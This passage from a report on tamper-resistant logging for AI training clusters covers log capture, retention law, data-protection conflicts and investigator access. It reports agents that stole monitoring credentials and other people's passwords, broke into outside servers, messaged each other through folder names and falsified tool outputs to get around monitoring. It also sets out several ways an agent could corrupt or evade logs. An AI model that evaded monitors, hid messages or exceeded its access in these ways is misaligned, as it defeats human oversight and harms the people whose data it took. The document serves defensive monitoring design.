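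Using a hypervisor does not necessarily make the observations more reliable. In OmniLog, the operating system still writes the entries, and the more privileged software only stores them safely. Gandhi and colleagues therefore treat everything logged after a takeover as worthless. A hypervisor that observes the machine directly could still record some true events, such as data leaving through the virtual network card, but it would have trouble telling which process sent the data. It can also slow the system down. Ahmad and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to 20% for a related design when the system calls on it often.

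Network hardware is the hardest of the four for an agent to reach from a sandbox, but its records contain the least detail. An agent can also evade these records without corrupting them, for example by sending data through a service that the lab considers normal. It is probably best to combine a host logger for detail with network records that the host cannot change.

### Separate administration

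All four capture points depend on login accounts, so an agent that obtains the right password may not need to break any software to interfere with them. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials for the company's monitoring sensors. OpenAI has not said whether those credentials would have let the agents switch the sensors off.

A lab can reduce this risk by running its log server under separate accounts whose credentials never appear on the training cluster. Mishra and Sekar configure WinSeal's remote server so that monitored machines can add entries but cannot read, change or remove them. The lab could also require two people to approve any early deletion. It would need a second set of accounts and staff, and repairs would take longer. A network fault would also leave entries waiting on the monitored machine, so Mishra and Sekar recommend signing entries as well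 where the connection is unreliable.

The people who administer the log server can still alter its records, and so can any AI agents that work for them. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that a recorder may collude with the agent it records, particularly if both run in the same process. They suggest an independent recorder or registration with an outside log. For a lab, independence should probably also mean that the model under investigation does not maintain the log server or decide which records to delete.

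### Write-once storage

Write-once storage prevents deletion instead of only detecting it. Schneier and Kelsey mention recordable discs and paper, which one investigator of an early network intrusion used by attaching a printer to a computer. Ahmad and colleagues note that somebody has to replace modern write-once drives by hand when they are full. The drives also lack a secure way to send their contents to a remote administrator, who has to request them through the possibly compromised machine and cannot prove that the data came from the drive. HardLog's device avoids both problems by letting an authenticated administrator read and delete entries remotely, but that makes the administrator's key another target.

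An agent that can generate unlimited log entries might, deliberately or not, fill storage that cannot delete anything, and new events would then go unrecorded. A lab could cap the log volume of each sandbox and record when a sandbox reaches its cap. Keeping all host records in write-once storage would be expensive and might conflict with duties to erase personal data. It would be easier to reserve this storage for small records such as the scheduler's history and the hourly roots of larger logs.

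### Checking independent records against each other

Of these defences, only comparing a transcript with a host log, or a host log with network records, can expose all four failures. Schneier and Kelsey describe a way to link the logs themselves. As in SNooPy, machines exchange the current hashes of their chains, so an agent that rewrites one log also has to rewrite the other. Each exchange takes only a few dozen bytes and protects the order and content of old entries, but it does not test whether the entries are true.

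Testing that requires two observations of the same event, and the benefit depends on how independent they are. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of corrupting the host log and a separate 10% chance of corrupting the network record. It then has only a 1% chance of corrupting both. Now suppose that one administrator account controls both records and the agent has a 5% chance of obtaining it. The chance of corrupting both becomes

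0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 6%.

Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared account, so giving the two records separate administrators would reduce it more than adding a third record under that account.

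## Privacy, secrecy and the rules on keeping logs

Complete records of a training cluster contain information that many people have reason to keep private. Host and identity logs record which employees logged in, what they ran and when. Transcripts contain users' conversations if the lab turns those into training data or agent tasks. Agents also add information about people who have never dealt with the lab. In July, OpenAI's agents gathered 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and a private file. Copies are probably still in the transcripts unless somebody has removed them.

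The same records also contain the lab's own secrets, which a company may define broadly. OpenAI, for example, had METR withhold part of a name that one agent had chosen for itself, on the grounds that it was intellectual property.

### Duties to keep records

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep AI logs. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). Article 12 lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. Providers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) and deployers, the organisations that use a system (European Commission, *Article 26*), must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. In July 2026 the European Union postponed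 all three articles, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

These articles will probably apply to very little of what happens on a training cluster. An agent practising software tasks is not normally a high-risk system, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a simulated environment. An accidental breakout from a simulation therefore probably does not count as real-world testing.

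Internal use of a finished model is a harder case. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so a lab that gives an agent to its own staff in Europe may already fall under the Act. But Article 2(6) exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reconciles the two by applying the Act from internal deployment onward, and not to earlier work. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, counts post-training as earlier work, and post-training would include most reinforcement learning.

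On that reading, the evaluations of July 2026 were probably exempt. OpenAI told METR that the model mainly responsible was a research model not intended for production. METR had no mandate to check whether the model would have contributed to products indirectly, for example by generating training data.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers more of the development process, but it applies to documents rather than raw logs. It is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways. Signatories assess serious risks over a model's whole lifecycle, including before release. They keep model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, according to the law firm Freshfields. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and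 colleagues, 2025) sets a five-year retention period for records of serious incidents.

Under the code, a signatory's incident report has to include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the deadlines as 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on severity, and 60 days after the incident is over for the final one. Describing the chain of events requires records, so the code gives labs an indirect reason to keep logs. But it does not specify how long to keep the logs of a run that nobody yet suspects.

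Two US states have similar laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Both require large developers to assess whether internal use of their models could lead to a catastrophe. Under the New York law, developers must send the state a summary of those assessments every three months, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

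California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is doubtful that the July incident would meet California's definition. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. ExploitGym was not designed to elicit deception, so the falsified tool outputs might qualify if somebody judged the risk to be that serious.

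The most demanding benchmark for retention comes from outside AI. In August 2021, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-31, which told federal agencies to keep most security logs in searchable storage for 12 months and in an archive for another 18. It asked them to keep full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours. The memorandum does not bind private companies, but a lab that followed it would have kept its records of every 2026 incident described above. The Government Accountability Office found that by August 2023 only three of 23 agencies had reached the level the memorandum required by then.

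| Rule | Records covered | Minimum period | Applies from | Effect on internal training and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months | December 2027 or August 2028 | Very little |
| EU code of practice | Model documentation and incident records | 10 years and 5 years | On signing | Covers risks during development, but sets no period for raw logs |
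| California SB 53 | Originals of published documents with redactions | 5 years | January 2026 | Covers risks of internal use, but sets no period for raw logs |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | 5 years | January 2027 | The same |
| Memorandum M-21-31 | Security logs of US federal agencies | 30 months for most | August 2021 | None, except as a benchmark |

None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to keep the transcripts of its July evaluations. Two other duties could, but they begin only after somebody has noticed a problem. The European Union's July regulation allows the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises advanced AI, to order companies within its remit to retain any data it considers necessary to assess compliance. American courts expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, as it presumably can after its agents have broken into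 somebody else's servers.

### Limits on keeping them

Data-protection law, by contrast, limits how long organisations can keep logs that contain personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep personal data only for a stated purpose and no longer than that purpose requires. Network security is a legitimate purpose, but the regulation sets no specific time limit. The French data-protection authority recommended in 2021 that organisations normally keep security logs for six months to a year, far less than the 30 months in the American memorandum.

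A lab that wants to keep logs for longer needs a reason specific to its own systems. Long dwell times are a good reason to keep records about agents for longer, but they do not justify keeping a year of every employee's commands. A lab may therefore need different retention periods for agents' sandboxes and staff accounts.

The law also limits staff monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania because its courts had not properly examined whether an employer had warned an employee that it would read his messages, or whether such intrusive monitoring was necessary. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk AI system on them. California's privacy law, which has covered employees since 2023, limits retention to what is reasonably necessary but allows a company to refuse a deletion request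 when it needs the data for security.

For a training cluster, these rules mostly favour keeping agents' records separate from employees' records. If agents never run under staff accounts, investigators can search the agents' activity without reading anything about employees. Shared credentials mix the two sets of records and make it harder to identify the agent.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

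The copyright case *The New York Times v. OpenAI* is a clear example of a conflict between a duty to keep data and a promise to delete it. OpenAI had told users that it would remove deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. The newspapers suing it wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their conversations.

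On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those it would delete at users' request or to comply with privacy laws. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business customers who used OpenAI's API. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers whose contracts provided for no data retention. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June.

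In October the court ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations, effective 26 September. The duty had lasted about four and a half months. OpenAI could return to its normal deletion schedule, but it had to keep the logs it had already preserved and continue preserving logs from accounts the newspapers had flagged. In a separate dispute in the same case, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

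The order concerned customers' conversations, not training rollouts, but a court could treat a lab's archive of transcripts the same way. A lab therefore cannot guarantee deletion on a fixed date, and it may have to hand over whatever it keeps for security to an opponent in a lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to keep less, possibly a stronger one than the cost of storage.

The conflict is harder to resolve for European users' data. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation justifies keeping data only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law, so an American order is not enough by itself. A separate exception for legal claims may cover the data, but a lab would have to justify relying on it for each group of records.

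### Erasing text from a log that cannot change

A person may have the right to have their data erased, but an append-only log is designed to prevent erasure. One compromise is to delete the text but keep its hash, so that the proofs for other entries still work. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging standard that expired in September, uses a version of this. Its log contains only hashes of an agent's inputs, outputs and reasoning. If these hashes must also be deleted, a "tombstone" replaces the entry and keeps the hash of the original entry, which the next entry in the chain depends on.

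This protects privacy, but an investigator cannot learn why an agent acted from a hash of its reasoning. Sharif's draft puts any raw text that a company wants to keep in a separate system, which moves the problem of erasure there. Anyone who can write to the storage could also hide evidence by replacing an incriminating entry with a tombstone. The chain would still pass its check, because the draft does not require a signed approval for the deletion.

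An attacker can also guess short, predictable data from its hash as easily as they can guess a hostname. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try every ten-digit phone number in ten seconds.

Encryption with a separate key for each person avoids most of these problems. It works as follows:

1. A key server, separate from the log, creates a random key *K*ₚ for person *p*.
2. The logger encrypts any text *m* about that person, together with a fresh random value *r*, which gives *c* = Enc(*K*ₚ, *r*, *m*).
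3. The log stores *c* and computes the entry's hash from *c*, not from *m*.
4. To erase the text, the key server destroys every copy of *K*ₚ.

After step 4, nobody can read *m*, but *c* has not changed, so its hash is the same and every proof that depends on the hash remains valid. Nobody can recover a phone number by guessing either, because computing the *c* for each guess requires the key. The method also works for write-once storage and old backups, where deleting the text itself may be impossible. If each of 200,000 people has a 32-byte key, the lab has to manage the deletion of only 6.4 MB of keys, even if they protect petabytes of data.

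Text about two people needs an extra step. Suppose an agent reads an email from Ana to Ben. The logger can encrypt the email with a one-time key *D*, then encrypt *D* with Ana's key and the result with Ben's. Reading the email then requires both keys, so either person can have it erased by having their key deleted. If the logger instead stores two copies of *D*, one encrypted with each person's key, the email stays readable until both Ana and Ben have asked for erasure, which helps investigators but makes whoever asks first wait for the other.

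The scheme assumes that the logger can identify whom a text is about. Often it can't, because an agent may collect a stranger's password in the middle of a long command output. A lab could give each stored piece of text its own key, search for the person when a deletion request arrives, and destroy the keys to the matching pieces, but the search would miss some. Destroying the key to a whole transcript would be more thorough, but it would erase the evidence of everything else the agent did.

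Key destruction also gives an agent a new way to delete evidence. If it gained control of the key server, it could make a year of transcripts unreadable while every proof in the log stayed valid. Two people should approve each destruction, and the server should wait before carrying it out. The GDPR normally allows a month to answer a request, which leaves room for a delay of two or three weeks. The server also needs a list of keys that it must not destroy during an investigation or under a court order. The 2025 court order that stopped the deletion of conversations would also have stopped the destruction of keys.

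Other copies can also survive. Investigators' notes may quote the text, and a model trained on a transcript may have memorised parts of it. Regulators may not always accept key destruction as erasure, because the encrypted text still exists and someone may have kept a copy of the key.

### What metadata still reveals

Destroying a key has no effect on data the log stores unencrypted, which usually includes times, sizes, account names, file paths and the links between events. A log might still show that user P17 logged in at about 2 a.m. on eleven nights and opened the same 16 MB file each time. One surviving entry that connects P17 with a name would identify the person.

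Metadata can also contain messages. OpenAI's agents wrote to one another in folder names, so encrypting file contents but not paths would have protected none of that text. But investigators need to match the path one agent wrote with the path another agent read, and encrypting paths makes that harder.

A keyed hash lets investigators match a write with a later read without knowing the file's path. The logger replaces each path with a code computed from the path and a secret hash key, so the same path always produces the same code. Investigators who need the path itself can ask for the separate key to its encrypted copy. The log still reveals how often each path appears and who used it, but destroying the hash key prevents anyone from later checking guessed paths against the codes.

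### What outside investigators can read and publish

METR's agreement with OpenAI mainly restricted what METR could publish. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it provided were unredacted. METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the public report. OpenAI sent redactions three times between 12 and 24 August. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

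These redactions make some results harder for the public to check. OpenAI redacted METR's reasons for roughly halving its estimate of the activity lost to container resets, along with the method for estimating how long each reset lasted. Readers have to trust METR on the correction, although the message test supports it.

The best argument for broader access is that a company cannot reliably select the evidence about itself, even in good faith. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts missed most of the relevant activity. METR asked for wider datasets on 3 August and received a nearly complete set only on 15 August. Investigators who could search the archive themselves would not have depended on OpenAI's search terms. They could also have traced the activity beyond 13 July, to the days when agents controlled parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

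OpenAI said it limited the quotations to protect its intellectual property. A competitor could use raw reasoning to train its own model, and when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it named competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the reasoning from users. The July transcripts also contain working attack methods and other people's credentials. Collecting a complete set takes staff time during an emergency. Because the access was voluntary, a company that regretted granting it could refuse next time, a concern METR shares.

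These are good reasons to restrict what investigators publish, but much weaker reasons to restrict what they read under a confidentiality agreement. Even for publication, a fixed number of excerpts is a crude limit, since a harmless excerpt counts as much toward it as a revealing one. The American state laws set a better rule for the documents they cover, requiring the developer to describe and justify each redaction where it can and to keep the original for five years. If OpenAI did the same with METR's drafts, a court or regulator could later check whether the cuts were reasonable.

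Under the European Union's July regulation, the AI Office does not need a company's invitation to inspect its premises in the EU, copy records, question staff or appoint independent experts. If a company refuses, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. The regulation protects business secrets and allows the Office to use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act. These powers could give investigators broader access than METR had, although the public might learn less. They apply only if the Act covers the activity, and it is doubtful that it covers internal training.

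### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction at capture | Anyone reading the removed text, including a thief | The text is gone for good, and mistakes are permanent |
| Split keys | One person, or an agent using one account, reading the archive | Delay while enough key holders respond |
| Logged queries | Unnoticed browsing | Little time, but the query log may reveal whom investigators suspect |
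| Access opened only by an incident | Routine reading of private material | Searches for incidents that nobody has noticed |

Redacting passwords and keys at capture makes sense, because an archive of working credentials would be a target for attackers. But blanking them out would have hidden how a stolen credential passed from one agent to another in July. Replacing each credential with a keyed hash would keep it traceable. Redacting names or reasoning is riskier, because someone has to decide what to remove before anyone knows what an investigation will need.

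When a key is split, several people each hold a share, and some minimum number of them must cooperate to recover it. In a toy example, the key is 7 and the arithmetic wraps around at 11, as a clock does at 12. The lab draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives three people its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. To someone with only one point, every possible key remains equally likely. Two people who combine the points (1, 10) and (2, 2) can calculate the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 in this arithmetic, and then the key as 10 − 3 = 7.

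The minimum number of holders needed to use a key affects how quickly an investigation can start. If each holder has an independent 80% chance of responding within an hour, a key that needs all of three holders is available within that hour only 51% of the time, compared with 94% for a key that needs any three of five. Waiting for holders is too slow for automated monitors, which would have to read the data before the logger encrypts it.

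Logging queries is the easiest of the four safeguards, but AI analysts can make too many queries for a person to review easily. METR's twelve sweeps over about 1,300 transcripts amount to some 15,600 readings, before any follow-up. It is more practical for a person to record each sweep's purpose and the records it may cover, then check for reads outside those limits. Neither the agents under investigation nor any employee who might be involved should have access to the query log.

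Opening the archive only after an incident best protects staff and users, but it could stop investigators from finding other incidents. Anthropic found its own incidents by searching past runs when it knew only of OpenAI's. A rule that required evidence against a particular run before opening its records would have prevented that search. A better rule would let investigators at other labs search the records of similar runs for a limited time after a serious incident at any lab, with wider access to a run only if the first search found something suspicious in it.
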